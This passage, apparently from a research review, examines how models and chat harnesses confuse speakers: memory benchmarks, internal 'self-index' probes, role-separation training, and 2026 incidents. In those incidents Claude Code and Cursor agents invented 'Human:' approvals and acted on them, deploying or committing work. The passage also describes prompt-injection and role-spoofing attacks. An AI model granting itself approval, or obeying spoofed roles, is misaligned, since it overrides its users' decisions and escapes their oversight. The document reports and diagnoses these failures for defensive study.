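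LoCoMo, a set of ten conversations between two named speakers averaging about 600 messages each, comes closer in one respect. *ENGRAM* (2025) describes it as testing who said what and when, as well as content. Of its 1,986 questions, 446 are "adversarial", meaning misleading or unanswerable. Such a question might ask about Anna's trip to Rome when Ben went instead.

Many researchers leave LoCoMo's adversarial questions out of their scores. Yadav's best score of 90.9% covers only the other 1,540 questions. *ENGRAM* also excludes the adversarial questions, and *Memori* (2026) does so to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. The highest published scores may therefore omit the questions most likely to expose a mix-up between speakers.

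Two recent papers did report results for the adversarial category. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), which organises memory around speakers, answered 370 of the 446 adversarial questions correctly (83%). *MutMem* scored 68.8% when a language model judged its answers and 84.3 on a measure of word overlap. Both results combine wrong-speaker questions with other misleading ones, so they don't show how often either system attributed something to the wrong speaker.

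LoCoMo scores also depend heavily on how the answers are graded. Yadav's answers scored 78.3% when the judge had only the reference answers, and 90.9% when it also had the conversation. *Mnemosyne* (2025) reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or incomplete. A gap of a few points between two systems is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

A memory system can also mix up speakers before the model starts to answer, and the model may then repeat the error. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one store. Three of them have a speaker who shares a name with someone in another conversation. For questions about these speakers, 54.3% of the prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by the other person in the conversation reduced this to 30.1%.

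### Answering from the wrong utterance

Studies of models that process speech show that a model can also remember a detail correctly but use it to answer the wrong question. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (Song, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio. In one example, one recording said that a backpack was orange and another said that a suitcase was purple. MOSS-Audio chose orange for both.

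In a controlled multiple-choice test, MOSS-Audio answered with the detail from the irrelevant utterance in 15.1% of cases and MiMo-Audio in 5.3%. In a separate test with natural speech, the researchers replaced neutral utterances with ones that named wrong answers. Accuracy fell even when the models received written transcripts, by 1.5 percentage points for MOSS-Audio and 17.9 for MiMo-Audio, so mishearing alone does not explain the errors.

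The models often still had the information they needed when they answered wrongly. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to identify which utterance the question was about and which answer belonged to each utterance. On the questions the models had answered with the irrelevant detail, the classifiers got all of this right 79% of the time for MOSS-Audio and 94.5% for MiMo-Audio. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the source.

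In one set of 2,048 questions, MiMo-Audio and MOSS-Audio also gave the irrelevant detail more often when they chose from four options than when they answered freely. The count rose from 22 to 94 for MiMo-Audio and from 151 to 175 for MOSS-Audio. A multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how often a model makes this mistake in ordinary conversation.

These errors mixed up two utterances in the history, rather than the user and the model. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tested confusion between people more directly, with a benchmark in which one assistant serves several users and must use their voices to remember who said what. For example, a user might ask what they had said about replacing a lamp, after another user had said something different about it.

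With histories of 32,000 tokens, the five proprietary models averaged 55.6% on questions about what was said but 32.7% on questions that depended on who said it. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored highest on the speaker questions, at 42.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41.5%. In the longest histories, 48% of the wrong answers to speaker questions were "binding" failures, in which the model detected a cue but linked it to the wrong content. An AI model sorted the errors, so this share is approximate.

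In VoxMem, Sethu and colleagues also tested the effect of length by adding more conversation around each question and its evidence, which they kept the same. Longer histories made questions about what was said harder, and speaker questions slightly more so. At 64,000 tokens, the models kept 66.5% of their 8,000-token accuracy on speaker questions and 70.3% on questions about what was said.

The results apply best to voice assistants that several people share. They don't carry over directly to a text chat, where role labels distinguish the user from the assistant, because VoxMem deliberately removed such cues. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a transcript without voices, its accuracy on speaker questions fell from 69.8% to 10.3%.

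*Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four older open-weight voice models recalled what the user and the assistant had said earlier in conversations of about ten messages. All four recalled the assistant's statements better than the user's. GLM-4-Voice, for example, scored 2.76 out of 5 on the assistant's statements and 1.94 on the user's. Three of the four related text models recalled the user's statements better.

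The researchers attribute this to voice models receiving the user's words only as sound, while having their own words as both sound and text. Like the LongMemEval results, this shows that a difference between "user" and "assistant" scores can come from how the system stores each party's words, even if the model does not confuse the two.

### What remains untested

Research on long conversations does not always test attribution. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split the instructions for a task across several messages and found that models did worse than when they received everything at once. They scored the finished work, so the results do not show whether the models confused their own statements with the user's.

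Some of the decline could still involve misattribution. Laban and colleagues describe models that make an assumption early on and then rely on it too heavily. A model might assume that a report should cover only Europe and later treat this as the user's requirement. Or it might keep track of the assumption as its own but fail to revise it. Asking the model who set the limit would help distinguish the two.

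Researchers have tested some 2026 models on related tasks. The models tested on VoxMem include Gemini 3.8 Flash, and *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* cites a system using Claude Opus 4.6 that answered 95.6% of LongMemEval questions correctly. Neither test requires a model to say whether a statement was its own or the user's, so a high score on either cannot rule out the errors that Ranjan and colleagues found.

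A more useful test of a current model would keep their delayed design but use claims and instructions from real chats. It would show the whole claim instead of a cue word, include claims that nobody made, and let the model answer in its own words. Running each conversation with and without a request to quote the original message would show whether the model can find the source when asked. The tester should also save the exact input for every question, so that an error caused by a message missing from the input is not counted as the model's failure.

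## What inside a model marks a message as its own

The word-pair test recorded only the models' answers, so it could not show whether a model that named the wrong source had lost the information or failed to use it. Li and colleagues also looked at the models' internal states and found that some models represent a message differently when it appears as their own, and that only these models could identify their own messages.

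### One text under three labels

The probe builds on the researchers' recognition test, in which the same text appears as an assistant, user or system message. Each text neutrally describes something, such as a ledger page with three numbered entries, and contains no "I" or "you", role name or instruction. The researchers asked the model who wrote the message and also recorded its internal states for each version. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers.

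The probe tests only whether the model uses the role marked in its input, so the model doesn't need to have written the text in the assistant message.

Li and colleagues use the term self-index for a difference in the internal states that marks a message as the model's own. In simplified form:

state = content + self-index (assistant version only) + other differences

If the self-index outweighs the other differences, the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version stands apart. The distance ratio R_A measures this:

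R_A = D(user, system) ÷ {[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)] ÷ 2}

D is the straight-line distance between two states. Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart, while the assistant version is 7 from the user version and 9 from the system version. Then R_A = 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The same calculation gives 9 ÷ 4.5 = 2 for the user version and 7 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.3 for the system version. The assistant version has the lowest ratio, so it is the odd one out.

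A layer carries the self-index if R_A is the lowest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of its depth carries it, either on the message itself or at the last token before the answer.

This criterion measures how consistently the assistant version stands apart, so even a small separation can meet it. For example, distances of 9, 10 and 10 would qualify, with an R_A of 0.9. In Qwen3.8-27B the separation was both large and consistent, with an R_A of 0.26 on the message text after the first layer.

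### Which models have the mark

Thirteen of the 25 open-weight models had a self-index, including all seven that recognised their own messages. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all seven having a self-index would be about 0.004 (1,716 ÷ 480,700). This calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are Qwen 3.8 models and two are gpt-oss models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that probability suggests.

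Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message was its own, and 0.07 or lower when it came from the user or system. Some models passed by much smaller margins. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B labeled only 17% of its own messages as its own, compared with 5% of system messages.

Six models had a self-index but did not use it to answer. GLM-4.6V-Flash had one at all 40 layers, yet without reasoning it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for its own messages and 0.54 for someone else's. Reasoning before the answer sometimes helped. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could not tell its messages from others' without reasoning (0.15 against 0.14), but with reasoning it claimed 66% of its own messages and none of the others. Models without a self-index did not get this benefit from reasoning.

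The mark also affects what a model writes when nobody asks about authorship. The models predicted different next words for the same text depending on whether it was their own, and a larger mark usually came with a larger difference (rank correlation 0.94). Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but lack a self-index, so architecture alone does not produce one. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the self-index comes from training models to act as agents, which requires a model to distinguish its own actions from the rest of its input.

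### Removing and creating the mark

To test whether models rely on the self-index when they answer, Li and colleagues altered it. For each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then copied the values along those directions from one version to the other and left the rest of the state unchanged. "Removal" gives the model's own message the values of a user message, and "installation" does the reverse.

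The table shows how often each model answered "you" before the edits and how much of the gap between the two rates each edit closed. At 100%, the model answers "you" as often for the edited message as for the version that supplied the values.

| Model | "You" for own message | "You" for user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
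| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every case, but installation was less reliable. In GLM-5.3-Flash, installation closed only 21% of the gap, even with 64 directions per layer. Edits along eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points, which is small compared with the effects in the Qwen and gpt-oss models but not compared with EXAONE's original gap of 19 points.

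Copying over the main differences between two roles changed little besides the models' answers about roles. This is more informative than the change in those answers, which could be expected. Under every edit, the models still answered at least 93% of questions correctly when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two other numbers.

The edits also changed behaviour in a game that never mentions authorship. A "setter" picks a secret number and a "guesser" tries to find it. One message says, "I'm the setter for this game," and the model has to work out whom "I" refers to. If that message is from the assistant, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it is from the user, the model should make a guess.

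Four models played the unedited game well enough to take part. Across different rules and reasoning modes, the edit shifted the model's role in the predicted direction in 13 of 18 tests, and it never shifted the role the other way. After removal, gpt-oss-120b went from always acting as the setter to never doing so. Removal had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when it ran without reasoning, so the model presumably had another way to work out its role.

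MiMo and EXAONE passed the recognition test but failed the unedited game, because they nearly always acted as the setter even when the user had claimed that role. A model may therefore correctly identify who wrote a message when asked, yet act as though someone else had written it. For example, a user might write "I'll cancel the old contract", and the model might cancel it itself.

### The effect of an empty reasoning block

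The three versions can differ in more than the role name. Qwen3.8-27B's template also puts an empty reasoning block before the model's own earlier messages, unless the template option "preserve_thinking" is switched off.

Without the block, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B claimed its own messages when it answered without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10, even though the assistant label was still there and the text had not changed. The self-index was still present on the message text at only nine of 64 layers, all too early to count under the criterion. With reasoning, the model still claimed 63% of its own messages, down from 96%.

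The gpt-oss models depended less on such formatting. When Li and colleagues hid the two tokens that the template adds to assistant messages, the share of its messages that gpt-oss-20b identified as its own fell from 77% to 61%, and the share for gpt-oss-120b fell from 97% to 94%.

Li and colleagues argue that formatting cannot fully explain the self-index. Installing it makes a model attribute a user message to itself even when the message has none of the extra formatting. Two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, also have a self-index although their templates add nothing to assistant messages. The installation result shows that the self-index is a real part of the model's internal state, but not that the role name produces it.

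In the main test, 11 of the 13 models with a self-index used templates that add formatting to assistant messages. These 11 included all seven models that recognised their own messages. But a model can recognise its own messages without this formatting. Gemma-4-31B's template adds none, and the model recognised its own messages when they answered a user's request, though not when they opened the conversation.

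This matters to anyone who reformats a conversation history, for example by stripping out reasoning blocks to save space, moving a chat to another model, or rebuilding it from an export. Even if the visible transcript keeps every word and role label, the model may become much worse at recognising its own messages.

The safest approach is to use the model's own template with its recommended settings, and to compare the exact input before and after any change. It also helps to ask the model, before and after the change, who wrote each of about 20 messages. That sample would make a drop as large as Qwen's obvious, but not one as small as gpt-oss-120b's.

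### Judging the speaker by the wording

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who is speaking partly by how a text sounds. Real conversations usually contain this cue, but Li and colleagues removed it by using bland descriptions that could have come from anyone.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can use both the label and the wording. The probe kept the wording fixed, so it could not measure the wording's effect. If many models rely mainly on wording, that could help explain why 18 of the 25 failed to recognise their own messages when the wording held no clues to who wrote them.

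Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested the effects of wording and formatting separately. They asked models whether a short snippet had come from a tool. In some conversations, the wording suggested the wrong role. In others, the formatting did, and the text was random material from the web. Wording hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but formatting often did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes because of wording.

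Chat templates mark the start of each message with a special token that cannot occur inside the message. In principle, a model can reliably tell whose message it is by looking back to the last such token and reading the role after it. But in ordinary training data, the role label, the formatting and the wording nearly always agree, so a model can do well in training by relying on any of them. Which one it relies on shows only when they conflict.

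Such conflicts can arise in a chat without any attacker. A user may paste one of the model's earlier answers into a new message, which is then labeled as the user's but written in the model's style. Or someone may rewrite one of the model's replies before continuing, which leaves text in a person's style under the model's label.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a model's certainty about the next word depends separately on who wrote the text and how it is labeled. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers and answers by four other models, and presented each as an assistant message, as a user message or without a template. The model was more certain when it had written the text, and also more certain when the text had the assistant label. A version of the model without chat training was no more certain about its own text, and format had only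 a modest effect on its certainty.

Training can change how closely the two effects depend on each other. In OLMo-3 32B, a model with published versions from several stages of training, learning from example answers made the model more certain about its own text only under the assistant label. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text under the user label and text with no label. This may partly explain why models differ in the cues they use. However, certainty about the next word differs from knowing who wrote a text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models relied on a different mechanism when they explicitly reported whether someone else had written the start of their answer.

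Without a label showing who wrote a text, models are often bad at recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. It proposes that a model might recognise its own output by checking whether the text matches what it had internally been preparing to write.

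Individual words do little to show who wrote a message either. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, depending on how the software split the text into tokens. Operators and users may still combine the same words in recognisably different ways.

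### Training models to separate roles

Developers train models to rank their sources, so that the operator's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's over those in a document. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training teaches a model to tell the sources apart. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data of this kind, then gave it a system message that limited what it could answer. They added a sentence cancelling the limits, either to the user's message or to the system message.

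A model that tracks roles should keep refusing when the user cancels the limits, but accept the change when the operator makes it. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the user canceled the limits and 99.2% when the operator did. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, apparently because it had learned to reject that kind of sentence wherever it appeared.

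Wang and colleagues found other shortcuts in a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The model recognised the operator's instruction partly by the type of task, so its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Training on swapped examples helped, but the retrained model relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the input. In one test, placing a general sentence before the operator's main instruction cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

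Edelman and colleagues had the same difficulty with Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models in which Li and colleagues found no self-index. Training it to ignore misleading formatting did not help it ignore misleading wording, and training it against misleading wording helped only slightly with a few kinds of formatting.

They had more success with detection. They trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal states whether the model was treating each token as part of a tool result. The software has a record of every message's true role, so it can flag any text that the model treats as coming from someone else. In tests on new cases, the classifier separated clean conversations from misleading ones almost perfectly. However, it requires access to the model's internal states, which most users of commercial models do not have.

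### Building the role into the input

Another approach is to attach the role to every token. A model normally starts with the same list of numbers, called an embedding, for a token no matter who wrote it. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method, Instructional Segment Embedding, that adds a learned embedding for each role (system, user, data or output).

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, compared this method with a fixed rotation. They paired up the numbers in each data token's embedding and rotated each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) became (−1, 3). Instructions kept their usual embeddings, so the same word had a different representation from the first layer on, depending on whether it belonged to an instruction or to data.

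The separation score is based on tests that place an unrelated command either among the instructions, where the model should obey it, or in the data, where it should not. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across six models. The learned addition gave no consistent gain. It made instructions and data easy to tell apart in the first layers, but this advantage largely disappeared in later ones.

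Wang and colleagues instead changed the position numbers a model uses to track the order of tokens. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message might begin at 109 instead of 9. They report that this gap substantially improved the separation of system and user messages.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, went further and gave each role its own parallel stream of text. In one test of commands hidden in data, the attack success rate fell to 42% for both models, from 76% for Qwen2.5-7B and 81% for Qwen3-4B. In another test, where users tried to extract a secret, attacks still succeeded at least 95% of the time. Su and colleagues trained small models on little data, so the method may perform differently at a larger scale.

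These experiments mostly measured whether models followed the right instructions, not whether they could say who had made a claim. *ASIDE* also covers only single exchanges and distinguishes instructions from data, so its results do not show whether rotation would help a model tell its own suggestions from the user's. Separate streams might help, because the model's words have their own stream, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

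### Longer conversations

Li and colleagues used texts of only 49 to 65 tokens and asked about authorship in the next message. Within those texts, the mark was stable in Qwen3.8-27B. The difference between the model's own message and an outside one was 99% as large in the last third of the text as in the first, while the difference between user and system messages halved. A long chat may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and these results don't show whether the mark stays stable over that length.

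In an ordinary chat model, later text does not change the states of earlier tokens, so the self-index on a message cannot weaken simply because the conversation continues. But when the model answers, it still has to find the right message among many others, some with the self-index and some without. A message written late in a long conversation might also receive a weaker self-index to begin with.

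A longer version of the probe could test both possibilities by adding ordinary conversation before the message in some runs and after it in others. If R_A on the message moved towards 1 as the earlier text grew, the mark would be getting weaker. If R_A stayed low but the model stopped recognising the message, the mark would still be there but the model would not be using it. The recognition question on its own could also be tested on closed commercial models, which were not among the 25, because it requires only their answers.

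## Finding out whether the software or the model mixed up the speakers

Li and colleagues knew exactly what text and labels their models received, but users of commercial products rarely see either. When a product credits a message to the wrong speaker, the model may have misread a correct label, or the software may have supplied a wrong one. Users reported a series of such errors in 2026, mostly in Claude Code, and many of the reports fit either explanation.

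### The reports, in order

Dwyer's report, the earliest of these, describes the draft article that went online with its errors on 27 January 2026. The message that Claude Code later credited to Dwyer ended with "Please deploy." Dwyer had been running coding agents with permission checks switched off, so no prompt interrupted the deployment. In a second case, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered in Dwyer's voice, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that "I" would check the Paris route by hand.

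The best-documented case comes from the programmer Daniel Janus, who published the log of a 16 March session as *Claude Conversation Log* (2026). He explains in *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude* (2026) that he was using Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 to translate a language-processing program from Haskell to Clojure. Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning should it save the work to the project's history. Several background commands then finished, and Claude answered yes to its own question.

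In April, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described two cases, one with Opus 4.6 and one with Opus 4.7, in which Claude Code was monitoring training runs unattended. Between checks it wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and acted on it, sometimes by changing how it monitored the runs. A commenter added a case from late March that closely resembles Janus's. Claude had asked whether to commit some work. It then received a notice that a background agent had finished, and wrote, "Yes, please commit." The commenter interrupted before anything changed.

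Dwyer wrote about the subject again the same month and blamed the harness, arguing that it was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as the user's words. An update to the article reported doubts about this explanation, because readers had described similar errors in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, and some had noticed them mainly in conversations close to the limit of the context window.

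The screenshots and Janus's log are good evidence that these exchanges took place. The readers' reports about other products and about long conversations are anecdotes. Nobody has published a rate for any of these errors, and we can't estimate one from these reports because people post the striking cases without counting the ordinary sessions. Dwyer saw the error several times in one day and then not again for months. Dwyer suspected that people notice it only when Claude gives itself permission to do something harmful.

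### Four possible causes

| Explanation | What to look for | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels text | The disputed words have the user label, but no user typed them | Correcting the label |
| The model writes the user's message itself | The words first appear in the model's output | Stating clearly that nobody has replied, or cutting the output off |
| The model misreads a correct label | The words have the assistant label, and the model still credits the user | Removing misleading cues, such as "Human:" |
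| The conversation is too long | The error becomes more common near the limit of the window | Shortening the conversation |

One strength of Dwyer's original theory is that it would explain why Claude later insisted that Dwyer had written "Please deploy". If the harness had labeled that sentence as the user's, Claude would have been reading its input correctly. But the disputed sentences don't sound like internal reasoning, since one thanks the assistant and another promises to check a website by hand.

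The commenter's excerpt is also evidence against a simple labelling fault. Claude Code's screen marks the user's messages with one symbol and Claude's with another, and "Yes, please commit" has Claude's symbol. The part of the software that draws the screen therefore identified the speaker correctly, though the request sent to the model might still have labelled the message differently.

Models can write a user's message. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) notes that developers train chat models on both sides of a conversation. The researchers had 11 open-weight models answer a question and then continue under the user label. Another model judged whether each continuation was a real reaction to the answer. When the models always chose the most likely next word, most rarely produced a real reaction and often repeated the original question. With more random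 sampling, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of real reactions rose from 0% to 22% on school mathematics problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on a set of expert science questions.

In one variation, which resembles the false approvals, Shekkizhar and colleagues added a general question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of the model's answer. In their example, GLM-4.7 had written a poem. Without the added question, it produced only planning notes under the user label. With the question, it wrote that the poem was great but that "I" had requested at least 350 words. In Dwyer's flight search, Janus's session and the commenter's case, Claude had also asked a question that was still unanswered.

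The researchers opened the user's message for the models, so the experiment does not show that models start such messages unprompted. Chat software normally stops a model when it produces the special token that ends its message. But a model can write "Human:" as ordinary text, and software that checks only for the special token would let it continue.

Once the false message is in the conversation, the model may misread it even if it is labeled correctly. Some models don't reliably mark their own messages internally. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that a plain-text statement that a passage came from the user could make a model treat it as the user's, and "Human:" is such a statement.

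Length is the least tested explanation. The models in Ranjan and colleagues' study confused their own words with the user's after only 20 short exchanges, so this kind of error does not require a nearly full context window, though length could still make it more frequent. Janus writes that a million-token window had become the default by the time of his session, which took about an hour, so the session may have stayed well below the limit.

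The most likely explanation for the false approvals is that the model wrote the user's reply itself and then acted on it. The published evidence does not show why Claude later attributed the instruction to Dwyer, because nobody outside Anthropic has seen which label the instruction had in the next request.

### Text in the user role that no user typed

Software can make these errors more likely by putting its own messages in the user role. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) counted how often this happens in the logs of 88 Claude Code threads. The analysis searched 17,305 user-role events for three pieces of text that the software inserts:

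| Text found in the event | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marker of a tool result | 14,960 | 86.4% |
| Marker of a system reminder | 632 | 3.7% |
| Marker of a skill (a stored set of instructions) | 48 | 0.3% |
| Any of the three | 15,009 | 86.7% |
| None of the three | 2,296 | 13.3% |

Tool results account for almost all of the 86.7%. Anthropic's programming interface has no separate tool role, so a harness returns a tool's output inside a user message, in a block whose type distinguishes it from text someone typed. Only 49 of the 2,345 events without tool results (2%) contained one of the other markers.

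The search makes mistakes in both directions. It discards an event containing a system reminder even if the user's own words follow the reminder. It also counts any text without one of the three markers as the user's. According to *Claude Code adapter notes*, the log stores compaction summaries as ordinary user records with a separate flag, which this search does not check. The share also depends on how much the agents used tools, and OpenAI's Codex, which logs tool output separately, does not have the problem. The count is a good reason not to treat every "user" record in a log as a person's words, but it doesn't measure how often a model is misled.

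Short notices in the user role may cause more trouble than the thousands of tool results. Anthropic's release notes describe several such faults. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and other web services as keyboard input, which let them approve a pending action. In July it added a statement to the notices about finished background tasks that no human input had occurred. Anthropic said this was to prevent Claude Code from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The July change fits the cases from March, where a notice arrived between Claude's question and its false answer, and suggests that the notice contributed. Anthropic has not published how often the approvals occurred or how well the change worked.

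Software can also mistakenly attribute a user's words to an agent. When users typed messages while viewing a subagent, a helper to which the main agent gives part of a job, Claude Code attributed those messages to the main agent. An Anthropic changelog entry from April or earlier records a fix.

Other software has had similar faults. In February, timvisher-dd (2026) traced a case in which a user typed "yes" and Claude answered something else. An adapter between Claude Code and another program had left an unfinished exchange about a background task in its queue, and the next request picked that up instead of the user's reply. To the user, it would have looked as if the model had ignored them. In *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, an internal notice appeared in the user's input box. It had not been sent, but pressing Enter would have sent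 it as the user's message.

### System messages inside a conversation

Since May 2026, harnesses have been able to put some of these notices in system messages partway through a conversation with Claude. Previously, the operator's instructions could appear only at the start. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was the first Claude model to accept system messages later in a conversation. In June, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* listed only that model. By November, its *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* listed eleven models.

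According to the documentation, these messages carry the operator's authority, so they override the user's messages when the two conflict. A harness can use them to report that a file has changed or that the token budget is running low. Anthropic warns developers not to put web pages, documents or tool output in them, because Claude would treat that text as the operator's instructions.

However, the system label does not always mean that the operator wrote the words. If a user types something while Claude is using tools, Anthropic recommends that the harness pass it on in a system message, introduced as a message from the user. But Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to distrust instructions hidden in tool results, and they may ignore a system message that directly follows a tool result. For these models, the user's words belong in the user message, in a separate block from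 any notice from the harness.

System messages also cannot replace every notice in the user role. A system message that contains text must normally follow a user message, and tool results count as user messages. If Claude has ended its message with a question and a background task then completes, the harness can't send the notice as a system message on its own. It has to put something in the user role while Claude is waiting for the user's answer. In November, Anthropic moved the text that add-ons called "mods" attach to a user's prompt out of system messages and into the user's message.

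### A confirmed fault that made Claude forgetful

Anthropic has confirmed one harness fault that looked like a model failure, the bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Its April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dates the bug from 26 March to 10 April and lists Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as affected. The bug did not affect the programming interface that other developers use.

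The bug does not explain the speaker errors. Dwyer's January cases and Janus's session came before it, and the LessWrong case with Opus 4.7 involved a model Anthropic released after the fix. Only the commenter's case from late March might have happened while the bug was active. The postmortem does not mention misattributed messages, and deleting reasoning would not by itself attribute new words to the user.

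It does show how hard diagnosis can be even with full access. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A user who sees Claude forget its own decisions has little chance of telling from the conversation alone whether the model or the harness is at fault.

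### How to find the cause

The following steps separate the possible causes:

1. Obtain the raw request, the exact input that the software sent to the model, for the reply containing the error and for the one before it.
2. Find the disputed sentence and every earlier copy of it.
3. Read its role label and block type.
4. Check who generated it. Compare it with the record of what the user typed and with the model's raw output.
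5. Replay the request with the label or notice corrected and everything else unchanged.
6. Repeat both versions often enough to compare the error rates.

A saved transcript is not a reliable substitute for the raw request. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, documentation for a monitoring tool, warns that Claude Code's transcripts usually omit the reasoning text and sometimes shorten long tool results. A developer can record the raw requests with a logging proxy, a program that copies traffic on its way to the model. Users of a consumer chat site normally can't do this, but they can give the company the request's ID.

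The log should record each request as close to the model as possible, because other software may change the request on the way. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how this happened with LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different providers. Claude Code had begun adding system messages inside conversations, about one every three turns. For six days in July, two versions of LiteLLM moved all of these messages to the start of the request on one route to Amazon's servers. The replies still looked correct, and customers noticed only because their costs had doubled or tripled. A log made before the requests reached LiteLLM would have missed the change, because the messages were still in their original places.

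A request can contain text that the model never receives. Anthropic lets developers mark a system message as valid for one turn only. The message stays in later requests, but the interface removes it before they reach the model. Someone investigating an error has to check for this setting before concluding that the model ignored a message.

To find out why a false user message appeared, an investigator can replay the conversation up to just before that message and let the model continue. To find out why the model later credited the message to the user, the investigator can leave it in and ask the model who wrote it. If the message was labeled "user" and the error disappears when the label is changed to "assistant", the harness caused the error. If the label was already "assistant", the next test is to remove "Human:" from the message or reword it in the model's usual style. Deleting unrelated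 earlier messages tests whether the conversation's length contributed. All replays need dummy tools, because with real ones the agent may deploy the article again.

On recent models such as Opus 5.5, editing an earlier message, even just to change a speaker label, invalidates the model's reasoning in all later messages. The original and corrected versions would then differ in both the label and the reasoning. Removing that later reasoning from both versions leaves the label as the only difference.

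One replay proves little, because a model's output varies between runs. Suppose a harness sends a notice about a finished task just after the model has asked for approval. In 200 replays of the original, the model invents an approval 24 times (12%). In 200 replays with an added sentence that no person has replied, it does so 6 times (3%). The difference is 9 percentage points, and its standard error is:

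√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval is therefore about 4 to 14 points. In this invented example, the unclear notice causes most of the false approvals, but the model still produces some without it, so both the notice and the model need attention. With only 20 replays of each version, the expected counts would be about two and one, a difference that could easily be chance. Even after 200 replays with no false approvals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200).

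### One case worked through

In May 2026, a user of Cursor's agent with Opus 4.7 reported several messages that the user had never sent, in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. After the agent offered options A, B and C, a message appeared that began with "Human:" and a date and contained the Chinese for "I choose B", inside the tags that Cursor puts around a user's message. The agent acted on it. Another message appeared repeatedly: "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off."

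The user could not see the raw request but supplied its ID and screenshots. Cursor's staff replied that two known bugs had combined, which answers the question of who generated each message:

- The "Continue" message came from Cursor's own software, which sent it even after the agent had completed a reply. The model did what an apparent user had asked. This was a software fault.
- The "I choose B" message came from the model, which had reproduced the tags in its own output. Cursor had not "escaped" the tags, meaning that it had not marked them as ordinary text, so the message could pass for a real one. The error began in the model, and the software failed to contain it.

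Cursor's staff later reported that software changes had made the "Continue" messages much less common, while they were still working on the invented "Human:" messages. This supports treating the two as separate faults.

The staff did not publish the label that "I choose B" had when the agent acted on it, so it is unclear whether the software or the model made the mistake. If the label was "user", the software had turned the model's text into an instruction. If it was "assistant", the model misread its own message. Reading the next request would settle this, and replaying it without the tags would show how much they contributed to the mistake.

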